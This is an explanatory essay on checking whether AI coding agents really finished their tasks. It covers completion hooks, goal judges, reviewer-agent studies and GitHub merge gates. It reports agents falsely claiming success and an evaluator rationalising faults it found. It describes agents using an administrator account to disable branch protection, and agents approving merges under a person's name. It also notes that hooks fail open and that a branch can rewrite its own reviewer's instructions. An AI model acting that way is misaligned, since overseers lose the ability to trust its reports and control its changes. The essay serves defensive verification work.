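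This gate is weaker than the one in the storage experiment because the worker can supply the evidence that the verifier reads. All eleven conditions could hold even if a record cites a test run that covers the wrong branch. The gate catches missing or incomplete evidence of completion more reliably than a well-documented false claim. Where a program can read the result directly, it should, and the records can explain how the worker produced it.

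Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 checks with a known outcome ended in success, or 99.5 percent. Read quickly, this looks like a system that almost always finishes its tasks correctly, but the figure has a different numerator and a different denominator:

pass share of checks = checks that accepted a claim ÷ checks that ran

task success rate = tasks that met their criteria ÷ tasks attempted

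Suppose a worker submits a task, and the gate blocks it but then accepts the repaired version. The pass share is 50 percent, and the task success rate is 100 percent. Suppose instead that a worker attempts ten tasks, abandons nine, and submits one that passes. The pass share is 100 percent, but the success rate is at most 10 percent. A gate that accepted everything would also have a perfect pass share.

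The mix of checks in the sample makes the figure even less informative. Of the 1,801 recorded checks, 1,784 came from tests, drills and other activity outside production, and 1,762 belonged to one concentrated burst. Only 17 came from production work, and the gate accepted nine and blocked eight. Of 69 production tasks, 11 had a recorded check. Some of the others may never have been ready to close, so 11 out of 69 isn't a coverage rate either. Nguyen and Tran say they can't compute a task-level rate, and they ran no comparison with an ungated system.

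Nguyen and Tran also tested a second checker, which they kept advisory. It flagged 518 cases as blocked or risky, and they counted just 2 of those flags as correct. If the checker had been able to block tasks, people would have faced hundreds of false alarms and would soon have had reason to override it. Fail-closed rules protect only against false closes, so a team should measure how much good work a new check would hold up before giving it the power to block.

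### Checks that keep a coding agent working

A coding agent normally decides when to stop and return control to the user. Claude Code lets the user run a check at that moment with a hook, which Anthropic's *Hooks reference* defines as a command or other handler that runs automatically at a fixed point in a session. A Stop hook runs when the main agent finishes responding, a SubagentStop hook runs when a helper agent finishes, and a TaskCompleted hook runs when an agent marks a task as complete.

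For the payment repair, the owner's programmer could write a TaskCompleted hook that runs the test suite. If the tests fail, the script returns exit code 2. Claude Code then doesn't mark the task as complete and passes the script's error message to the agent, which can keep working. A Stop hook works the same way, except that it keeps the agent's turn from ending. In both cases, the outcome depends on a program outside the model, so the agent can't change it by wording its report more confidently.

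These hooks fail open, however. If the script has the wrong path, crashes or times out, the agent can stop and the task can close. The same happens if the script returns exit code 1, the conventional sign of failure, without output that Claude Code can interpret. For many other events, the user can add a setting that treats a broken hook as a refusal. Anthropic states that this setting has no effect on the completion hooks, because a refusal would send the agent back to work and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run.

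That reasoning protects the user from an agent that keeps working to no purpose, but it leaves the submitter with a task that closed without a check. A less obvious exception applies when a script returns code 2, prints nothing to standard output and gives an error message such as "No such file or directory". Claude Code treats this as a broken hook and lets the action proceed. A script that checks for a deliverable and passes on the operating system's error message could therefore detect that the deliverable is missing and still fail to stop the task from closing.

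The agent can also stop while a check is still failing. After Stop hooks have sent the agent back eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the next refusal and ends the turn. The count returns to zero whenever the agent uses a tool, so the limit applies only to an agent that keeps answering without using any. The user can raise the limit. Stop hooks don't run if the user interrupts the agent or if an error in the connection to the model ends the turn.

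The programmer should try the hook with a deliberately failing test and then with the script removed, to see both outcomes. An administrator can place hooks in centrally managed settings, which a project's own settings can't disable. The test command still runs whatever tests the project contains, so the worker shouldn't have permission to edit them. The task system should treat the end of a turn as a completion claim, rerun the tests itself, and leave the task open if that run produces no result.

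Claude Code's `/goal` command is easier to set up but provides less assurance. The user types a condition, such as all tests in a folder passing, and the agent keeps working towards it. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, a small, fast model judges whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. This model reads only the conversation and does not run commands or open files, so the agent controls what evidence it gets.

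The test output in the conversation comes from the test program, so it is better evidence than the worker's claim that "all tests pass". But the worker may have run the wrong tests, or changed the code after running them. Anthropic advises users to name the command that should prove the result and to state what must not change. It also suggests adding a clause like "or stop after 20 turns" to limit the run. With that wording, the condition may count as met after 20 turns even if the tests still fail, so a script that treats "goal achieved" as "tests passed" could close an unfinished task.

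OpenAI's Codex has a similar command. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the agent may stop because it has succeeded, the user paused it, its budget ran out, or it needs an answer from the user. Any program that acts when such a run ends has to check why the agent stopped.

Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a short guide for programmers, recommends asking the agent for evidence such as test output or a screenshot, because reading it takes less time than repeating the check. This is sensible advice for a person with many sessions to review. The shortcut is much less useful when a program does the checking, because rerunning a test suite usually takes little effort and the result doesn't depend on what the agent chose to show.

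### Reading the result from a screen

Some agents use a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. If the submitter has no access to the databases behind the applications, which may be the case, the result can be checked only on the screen. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system built for this situation.

In their example, someone asks an agent to postpone a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, while a flight booking has to stay as it is. TaskVM stores the first two as the desired state and the booking as the state to preserve. When the agent reports completion, a separate verifier takes new screenshots and compares them with both lists:

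valid ⇔ observed state satisfies desired state, and observed state satisfies preserved state

The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when". The verifier also requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, so an agent can't take credit for a value that was already there. The verifier does not share the worker's conversation or instructions. But it is also an AI model, and in the tests GPT-5.6-sol performed every role, so the verifier could misread a screenshot in the same way as the worker.

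The researchers compared TaskVM with two ordinary screen-operating agents, one that acted directly and one that planned first, on 36 tasks. A hidden program with access to the applications' internal state judged the results, including whether protected records had stayed the same. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 tasks, the direct agent in 18, and the planning agent in 17. The direct agent often declared success before a web page had saved its changes, and the planning agent sometimes altered neighbouring fields.

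A difference of three or four tasks in 36 could easily be chance. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent, averaging roughly nine minutes a task instead of four. Its score reflects the whole system, including the stated contract and the ability to undo actions, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the separate verifier. Of the 36 tasks, 15 still failed at least one requirement.

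In a further study of 37 people, participants trusted TaskVM more than a chat interface, even though both replayed the same execution results. Seeing the desired and observed values side by side may justify the extra trust. But a submitter could be just as confident when the verifier has misread the screen, so reading the application's data directly is better wherever the application allows it.

A screen may also show a booking that the server has not yet saved, or only the first page of a list whose second page the agent has damaged. The verifier can confirm that a protected record is unchanged only if someone named that record and the screenshots include it.

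### Conditions that nobody wrote

A program enforces only the conditions written into it. In the storage experiment, a file with the right number of bytes but the wrong contents would have passed the placement check. Later readings contradicted none of the accepted placements, but they counted the same bytes and would also have missed the error. Orzechowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the condition being checked. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would catch the difference, but the service has to supply it and the check takes more effort.

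Side effects are harder to cover because the submitter has to anticipate them. During the storage experiment, agents tried 117 times to use tools that were not part of their task, and the system blocked every attempt. In 64 of those attempts, the tool was for setting rules and offered another way to place the file. Without the block, an agent might have put the right file at the right site but also left behind a standing rule, which checking the byte count could not have revealed.

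The payment check has the same weakness. It can catch a double charge by the card company only if the submitter adds a condition on the company's record of charges and lets the program read that record.

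## Using a reviewer agent

A program can count the transactions in a database, but it can't decide whether the message customers see after a retry makes clear that they have paid only once. If the shop owner adds that criterion to her list, someone has to read the message and judge it. She can do this herself for one repair, but with fifty tasks a day, she may want a reviewer agent to look first.

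A reviewer agent is useful when a criterion requires judgment or is impractical to test with a program. It is a poor substitute for a program that can read the result directly. In the storage experiment by Orzechowski and colleagues, the AI judge rejected most of the successful placements that the program recognised.

In experiments, AI reviewers have scored from little better than guessing to above 90 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from what the reviewer could read and what it had to decide.

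### Judging from the conversation alone

Advani tested a simple reviewer: a language model that reads the record of an agent's run and decides whether the agent completed the task. Five models each judged about 300 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, roughly a third of them false successes, under five sets of instructions. In the plainest version, Advani asked whether the task was complete. The other versions removed the agent's closing message, added a five-point checklist, removed everything the agent had written, or told the judge to go through the conversation turn by turn.

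Each judge gave every run a score for how likely it was to be a false success. Advani summarises the scores with a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one false success and one real success at random. AUROC is the probability that the judge finds the false one more suspicious, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(score of false success > score of real success) + ½ P(scores equal)

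A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flips a coin scores 0.5.

| Judge | Plain question | Closing message removed | Full task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

None of the 25 combinations exceeded 0.640. The full specification, which the agents never had, slightly helped two of the three judges that received it.

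Advani attributes the judges' poor performance to their treating confident wording as evidence of success. Three of them rated the likelihood of failure, on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.27 to 0.36 points lower for runs with phrases like "successfully" than for runs where the agent admitted failure. That gap alone doesn't show a mistake, because an agent's admission is good evidence that it failed. A better test is to remove the closing message. Doing so improved the performance of four judges and worsened that of the fifth, but all five still did poorly, so confident closings can explain only part of the problem.

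In AppWorld, the judges saw only the agent's sequence of calls to other programs, so confident prose could not mislead them. They had to separate false successes from failures that the agent had reported honestly. Advani found that they tended to take a long sequence of calls as a sign of completion. The best AUROC was 0.537, which GPT-4o reached when its instructions pointed out that calls that only read data can't complete a task that requires a change. With the same hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.274, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

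### Word counts that beat the judges

Advani also trained much simpler classifiers on runs with known outcomes. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to the distinctive ones, and learn which tend to appear in false successes. Two versions reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks that were not in their training data, and a small neural network did no better.

Suppose a person has time to inspect one run in ten. Advani reports that one classifier's picks would include 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, compared with 58 percent of the judge's, but the two were tested on different mixes of runs. The published figures imply that about 7 percent of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45 percent of the judge's. If the judge had been tested on the classifier's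 mix, it would have found about 16 percent of the false successes, and about 11 percent of its flags would have been correct.

The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they learned from labelled examples of the same kind of work, and the judges had none. The classifiers also don't check whether a refund exists. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to 0.70 or below. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field brought one version's AUROC back to about 0.8. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases, for both classifiers and judges.

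A classifier takes about a millisecond per run, so it's a quick way to choose which completed tasks a person should inspect, but it can't certify that any of them are done.

### Newer judges with more to read

Advani's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced most of them. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested more recent models on code. Each judge received a description of a software problem and an agent's proposed fix, and decided whether the fix solved the problem. It couldn't run the code. The fixes came from 35 versions of a coding agent, which all attempted the same 250 problems. Li checked the judges' decisions against the results of the projects' own tests.

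| Judge | Failed fixes accepted (median) | Successful fixes rejected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

Suppose a worker submits 100 fixes, of which 70 work and 30 don't. At its median rates, GPT-6 Sol would accept about 54 good fixes and 12 bad ones. Bad fixes would make up 18 percent of those accepted, down from 30 percent of those submitted, but the reviewer would also send back 16 good fixes. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, because a project's tests can miss faults or reject a valid solution.

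Li also found that judges were more likely to accept failed fixes from more capable agents, even on the same problems. A team that upgrades its worker but keeps the old reviewer may therefore end up with a weaker check. The finding is a correlation across published agents, and Li saw the same pattern with a second family of coding agents.

One of Li's experiments is directly relevant to Advani's explanation. Li compared the judges' verdicts with and without the agent's own final message, for 21 agents and 100 problems, and found that the message did not measurably increase false acceptance. Confident wording may matter less when the judge can see the work itself, but Li's and Advani's experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

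Judges do much better at separating successful runs from failures of every kind. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.87 for Claude Haiku, 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.93 for Claude Opus.

This is probably an easier question than Advani's, because some failures are obvious from the record, whereas every false success ends with the agent claiming success. The judges were cautious at their ordinary settings. They recognised only 35 to 65 percent of the successful runs, but 77 to 89 percent of the runs they accepted were real successes. They were also bad at noticing side effects, although only 19 runs in the sample had any.

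The highest agreement rates come from judges that work through a list of criteria. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5, running in the Codex coding program, judged Claude Opus 4.8's work on 50 tasks. It agreed with a human on about 96 percent of 941 decisions, and two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, reports 95.7 percent agreement on individual criteria and 97 percent on whole tasks.

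An AI judge can agree with human experts and still be wrong. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts received the same instructions, completion criteria and list of database changes as the AI judge. This is a fair way to measure agreement, but if the material leaves out a fault, both the experts and the judge will miss it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) addresses this by recording whether any trace of each planted fault reaches the judge's input.

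### Checking claims against the work record

Yang and colleagues gave their reviewer, FaithDetector, a narrower job. Built on GPT-6 Astra, it receives an agent's report and the record of the work that preceded it. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. Its instructions draw on the categories of error the researchers had found in earlier reports, such as attributing a test result to the wrong version.

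They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The result is a macro-F1 of 93.06 percent. An F1 score combines precision P (the share of flagged claims that really were unfaithful) with recall R (the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flagged):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful claims (88.91 percent) and faithful claims (97.21 percent). This average hides some of the errors that matter to a certifier. Of the roughly 480 unfaithful claims in the sample, FaithDetector would have missed around 62. It would also have wrongly flagged around 42 faithful claims.

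The baseline gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It scored 80.42 percent and caught only 59.71 percent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 86.98 percent for FaithDetector. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. Only FaithDetector detected the discrepancy. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

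These results need not conflict with Advani's.

| | Advani's judges | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent complete the task? | Does the record support this claim? |
| Evidence | The conversation and tool output, without the final database | The report and the record of the work before it |
| Reference answer | The final state of the database | Two researchers' reading of the same record |
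| Model | Five models from 2024 and 2025 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Best result | AUROC of 0.640 | Macro-F1 of 93.06% |

The two scores measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. More importantly, FaithDetector's input always contained the answer, because the researchers left out claims that the record couldn't settle, whereas Advani's judges had to infer the state of a database they couldn't open. The judge in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scored between 0.433 and 0.483 on an earlier version of the customer-service tests, and the paper argues that the conversation often doesn't contain the answer. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

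Missing evidence can't fully explain this, since Advani's judges did see the tools' output and three of them also had the specification. The newer model probably helped FaithDetector too. But Li's recent judges still accepted many bad fixes, so a newer model is not enough by itself. No experiment has varied the question, the evidence and the model one at a time.

FaithDetector also covers only part of what a certifier needs to know, since an accurate report can describe work that doesn't meet the criteria. And if a card company fails to process a refund without reporting it, the agent's record may still support the false claim that the refund went through.

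Records often contain useful evidence that the worker ignored. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that 72 percent contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. The researchers conclude that an independent judge reading that evidence could have caught many of the errors. But they didn't test such a judge, and the AI model that annotated the runs knew that each had failed, which makes warning signs easier to spot.

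### A verifier that writes its own tests

A reviewer agent can also produce evidence in a form that a program can run, as the verifiers did in Sion and April's seeded-fault experiment. The experiment used three services. Sion and April wrote the first, for documents and payments, and planted 14 faults in it. Models from two other companies wrote the other two, a room-booking service with 17 faults and an equipment-loan service with 15. Each fault was a single small change that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

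Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the worker. The verifiers started with fresh conversations and wrote tests from the specification, from the code, or from the specification first and then the code. The procedure ran five times per service.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | All faults detected | Correct programs blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0 |
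| Same model, from the specification | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 13, or 6 after correction |
| Same model, with the code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 11, or 6 after correction |
| Same model, specification then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 14, or 8 after correction |
| GPT-5.5, specification then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 4, or 0 after correction |

The correction removes the effect of the defect in the testing program that one worker had pointed out.

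Sion and April found that the verifier that read the specification and then the code detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the worker's tests did, 1 less often, and 34 equally often. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). In the loan service, the worker and the same-model verifiers found the same 14 of 15 faults every time, so the difference came entirely from the other two services.

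The same-model verifier did better than GPT-5.5, the other company's model, on 13 faults, did worse on none, and tied on 33. With the defect corrected, it did better on 10 and worse on none.

False alarms were rare per test but common per program. In the best condition, only 0.7 percent of the verifier's tests were genuinely wrong, yet more than half of the correct programs would still have failed at least one test. A large set of tests makes this almost inevitable. If each of 100 tests has a 0.7 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

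1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50 percent

The experiment also couldn't show how often a verifier catches a worker's real mistakes, because all of the worker's own programs were correct. It instead measured how well each set of tests would catch planted faults.

### Whether models favour their own work

When the same model is both worker and reviewer, it may favour its own work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises the early evidence. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI judges tend to prefer output like their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that the better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text.

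Detailed criteria don't remove self-preference bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found it even when judges marked answers against a list of requirements. It was stronger for longer answers and for answers the judge recognised as its own.

But some of the early measurements were flawed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model judging its own answers against a much weaker model's may prefer its own every time and be right. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data on models' preference for AI-written text and detected no additional preference for a model's own. Li made 14 comparisons between judges and workers of the same family on agents' runs. A Claude judge accepted failed Claude runs 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures, but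 a Llama judge accepted failed Llama runs 7.9 points less often. Li considers the results compatible with a modest bias or none.

When the criteria involve taste, a submitter can reasonably use a reviewer made by another company as a precaution. This isn't worth much if that reviewer finds fewer faults, as happened in the seeded-fault experiment. Testing reviewers on work with known faults is a better way to choose one than going by which company made it.

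### A developer's builder and evaluator

An Anthropic engineer has published an account of separating the agent that builds an application from the agent that evaluates it, which InfoQ covered in April in *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026). The engineer found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. A separate evaluator was still lenient, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

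In this design, a planning agent expands a short request into a specification. Before each stage, the builder proposes what it will deliver and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until they agree. One stage, a level editor for a game-making program, had 27 criteria. After the builder finishes, the evaluator operates the running application through a web browser, as a user would, and also tests its database. The stage fails if any criterion scores below its minimum.

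The evaluator needed a lot of tuning. In early runs it found real faults, rationalized them as unimportant, and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even then, it missed faults in features it hadn't tested thoroughly.

In one comparison, a single agent produced a game maker whose games didn't respond to the player, while the three agents produced one that worked. The second run cost more than 20 times as much and also had the planner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution. With a stronger model, the engineer found that the evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the builder could already do reliably, but still helped with harder ones.

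The two agents also agree on the criteria without a submitter's approval, so if both misunderstand the request, the evaluator will certify an application that meets their criteria but doesn't match the request.

### A procedure for the review

The following procedure combines steps from these experiments. Nobody in them tested all the steps together.

The reviewer starts with an empty conversation and the approved criteria. Before it opens the result, it writes down how it will test each criterion and what it finds unclear. When Sion and April's verifiers worked from the specification before seeing the code, they raised at least one open question in 91.1 percent of runs. For example, they often asked whether an empty payment key was valid. The verifier that saw the code from the start never asked about the points the researchers had deliberately left open, perhaps because the code had already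 settled them.

The reviewer then gets direct, read-only access to the result. For the payment repair, that means the test version of the shop, the code, and the database records. The worker's summary or selected screenshots are not enough, because the worker may leave out what is wrong.

During this first pass, the system withholds the worker's account except for the location of the files. Li's experiment suggests that the account may do little harm when the reviewer can see the work, but withholding it takes almost no effort. The system should also withhold other people's verdicts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect an agent's work and confirmed that all 21 files had been moved. When it also read that an expert had found the work unsuccessful, it confirmed the same fact but marked the requirement as unmet, based on a reading it called "debatable".

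After the first pass, the reviewer receives the worker's report and tests each statement in it, as FaithDetector does. A false statement about a minor detail needn't keep the task open if the result meets the task's criteria. The worker should still correct it, because later workers may rely on the report.

As in the reports that Sion and April propose, each criterion gets its own verdict and evidence. The reviewer must be able to answer "cannot tell". Without that option, it has to guess whenever the evidence is missing. These are examples for the payment repair:

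| Criterion | Verdict | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a retry, the screen makes clear that the customer paid once | Not met | A screenshot showing "Payment received" twice, and the steps that produced it | The worker receives the steps and the criterion |
| The help page describes retries correctly | Met | Each statement on the page, beside the test that supports it | None |
| The receipt email won't lead customers to think they paid twice | Cannot tell | The test system doesn't send email | The task stays open until the owner arranges a test |

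The reviewer should judge only the approved criteria and report any other problem separately. In one of Li's customer-service comparisons, a judge ranked the weaker of two agents first because it penalised the stronger agent for a habit that did not count under the scoring rules.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NavHarness*, implemented several of these steps for robots that search a house. When the navigating agent reports reaching its goal, a separate judge receives the goal, camera images, the map and records of the robot's movements. The judge doesn't see the navigator's conversation or self-assessment, and it answers complete, incomplete or unknown. But its objection can send the navigator back only once. The task can still close if the judge answers "unknown" or if the navigator asks to finish a second time. This keeps a robot from searching forever, but a fail-closed system would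 leave the task open and ask a person.

Before relying on a reviewer, the submitter should try it on finished tasks with known results, including some with planted faults, and count both the bad work it accepts and the good work it rejects. The submitter has to repeat the trial when the worker changes. When Li corrected the judges' scores for a new agent version using error rates measured on the previous one, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

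## Code review and merge as the closing step

When a program or a reviewer agent accepts the payment repair, nothing changes in the shop until someone acts on the verdict. For code, this usually means merging the worker's branch, a separate line of the code's history, into the main version. Many teams treat the merge as the end of the task, and their software closes the task at the same time.

### From the agent's branch to a closed issue

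Suppose the shop keeps its code on GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, and the owner has recorded the double-payment fault there as issue 12. The agent commits its work to a branch. Each commit is a saved version of the code with an identifier calculated from its contents. The agent then opens a pull request, which is its completion claim.

Next, a program runs the automated tests on the latest commit. If the worker is Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, the tests don't start until a person presses a button. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that the testing programs may have access to secrets such as login tokens. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this pause. The person who presses the button is judging only that the code is safe to run, not that it works.

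Reviewers read the change, comment on it, and either approve it or request changes. Then someone with permission merges it. If the pull request's description contains "Fixes #12" and the merge goes into the default branch, GitHub closes issue 12 automatically.

The worker usually writes that description, so it also chooses which task the merge will close. If the repair needs one pull request for the server and another for the checkout page, merging the first with "Fixes #12" in its description will close the issue with half the work missing. Reviewers should check the issue reference as well as the code.

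| Step | Who acts | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | The worker | Which code the worker is offering | Whether it works |
| Permission to run the tests | A person, unless an administrator has removed the step | Someone considered the code safe to run | Whether it will pass |
| Automated tests | A program | This commit passes these tests | Anything the tests leave out |
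| Review and approval | An account other than the author's | That account accepted this commit | Whether its owner read the code |
| Merge | A person, script or agent with permission | The change is in the main version | Whether customers have it yet |
| Closing the issue | GitHub, following the reference in the description | Someone merged a linked change | Whether the result meets every criterion |

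### Why a merge can serve as a verified close

A merge leaves a better record than most closing steps. GitHub records which account approved the change, which commit it approved, the result and time of each test run, and which account merged the change. Altering the code after approval creates a new commit with a new identifier, so the alteration is visible. A team can also protect a branch so that GitHub blocks a merge until the required tests pass and an account other than the author's approves.

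Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, turned these features into a test that a program can apply to any past merge. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose three engineers and many agents merged 786 pull requests between July and October 2026. Let h be the last commit of a pull request and t the time of the merge. Then

gate satisfied ⇔ a non-author approved h before t, and the required test passed on h before t

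An approval that GitHub has cancelled does not count, and neither does a test that passes after the merge. A reviewer's later verdict replaces their earlier one.

Commit h may still differ from what ends up in the main version. If other people have merged changes since the worker started, the merge combines their code with h, and the combined code may never have been tested. A team can require the worker to bring its branch up to date before merging, or use a merge queue, which tests the combined result.

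Manji applied the test to every merge except automatic updates of third-party code.

| Period | Merges | Gate satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Until 27 September, when administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, when they switched protection off for some merges | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

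Protection worked wherever the team left it on. The earlier failures were mostly missing approvals, since the required test had passed before 379 of the first 391 merges. In the second period, agents used an account with administrator rights to suspend the rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. Most of these exceptions were made during an emergency that the team had declared and logged, but merge requirements don't constrain an agent that can switch them off.

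On 1 October, while protection was off, a merge script recorded four changes as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The script had read a combined status for the pull request instead of the result of the required test on the exact commit. Manji's team rewrote the script to fail closed, so that it merges a change only if it finds that result and the test passed.

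The six exceptions after 3 October came from a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each builds on the one before. An agent merged seven of them into one another in 58 seconds, on branches the team had chosen not to protect. Every merge changed the next pull request's last commit, so six merged with approvals of outdated code, before any test had started on the new code. The combined change of 1,325 lines then had to pass the gate on the main branch, where GitHub cancelled the old approval and an engineer gave a new one. This is a reasonable way to work, as long as nobody treats the earlier merges as verified closure.

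### When an agent approves through a person's account

The perfect score on the main branch hides a more serious weakness. Manji's agents had no GitHub accounts and used Manji's. When an engineer opened a pull request, an agent reviewed it and approved it under Manji's name. Of the 263 merges, 71 (27 percent) had no other valid approval, and 57 of those changes also carried a marker showing that an agent had helped write them.

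Some of these approvals relayed a decision Manji had made, and for others Manji had left the decision to the agent. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish who decided on any of the 71 merges, and they can't be counted as 71 cases without human judgment. A rule that only compares accounts, like the one Sulpovar and colleagues describe, can't detect an agent using someone else's account.

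The engineers' approvals also relied partly on agents. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code under review. In one case, an engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated run.

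The record of an approval can also omit the reviewer's conditions. The same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and an agent or person using Manji's account merged them without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should request changes and approve once the worker has met it.

Giving agents separate accounts helps, but on GitHub, an account with permission to open pull requests can also review them. Manji therefore proposes listing only people in the code-owners file, which records who is responsible for which code. The team would then require approval from someone on that list. Agents could still comment and approve, but their approval would not meet this requirement. Only people could change the protection settings. Manji's team had not yet tried this arrangement.

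### GitHub's rules for changes that Copilot writes

Copilot has its own identity, which creates a different loophole. If a programmer asks Copilot for a change, Copilot is the author, so the programmer could approve it as a supposedly independent reviewer. One person could then put any code into a protected branch.

GitHub closes this loophole by not counting the requester's approval. Its *Review output from Copilot* currently says that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number", and another reviewer must approve before the merge. This wording doesn't specify whom "your" refers to, but an older version of GitHub's guidance applies the rule to the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. That person can still approve it without affecting the total.

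The rule applies only if the repository, where a project's code is stored, requires approvals. A shop owner working alone may have no such requirement, and if she turned it on, she couldn't meet it without help. Her own check would still make the merge a verified close, since Copilot did the work. GitHub's stricter rule protects a team against one of its members as well as against the agent.

Copilot can also review pull requests. GitHub says that by default it leaves a comment, which does not count as an approval. Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and in a repository they can choose which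 file paths Copilot may approve.

If anyone adds a commit after Copilot has approved, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a human reviewer's. Copilot then reviews the new code only if the team has configured it to review every push or someone asks for another review.

The effect of these settings depends on how many approvals a team requires. Copilot can satisfy a one-approval rule without any human reviewer, or take the place of one of the two people when two approvals are required. Before turning the feature on, an administrator should test whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot wrote.

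### Whether an AI approval should count

At Bashi AI, agents were already supplying approvals under a person's name, and those approvals counted. If Copilot approves under its own name, an auditor can at least see which merges relied on an AI reviewer and look at those first.

A Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds, and GitHub estimates the AI charge at 5 cents to $1 for a light review and 25 cents to $5 for a more thorough one. A team could let Copilot approve corrections to help pages and keep human reviewers for changes to payment code.

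The obvious objection is accuracy, since Li's recent judges still accepted many failed fixes. Copilot may have a lower error rate because it can examine the whole repository, which those judges couldn't. But GitHub warns that Copilot may miss problems and advises teams to add a human review, so a team that replaces its only human approval with Copilot's is going against that advice.

A less obvious weakness is that Copilot reads the project's guidance for reviewers from the branch under review, which lets programmers try out new guidance before merging it. An agent can therefore change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request that is being reviewed. It can tell the reviewer to accept a fault without intending any harm, for example by adding "retries may create duplicate records" to the project notes to explain its own design.

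Copilot also skips some files, including `package.json` and `Gemfile.lock`, which list the outside software that a program uses. A change to one of these files can bring in thousands of lines that nobody on the team wrote. The paths that Copilot may approve should exclude those files, the reviewer's instructions, the tests and the files that control the tests. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a separate setting that can require approval from a named team for particular paths. GitHub's example is two reviews from the security team for any change to the login code.

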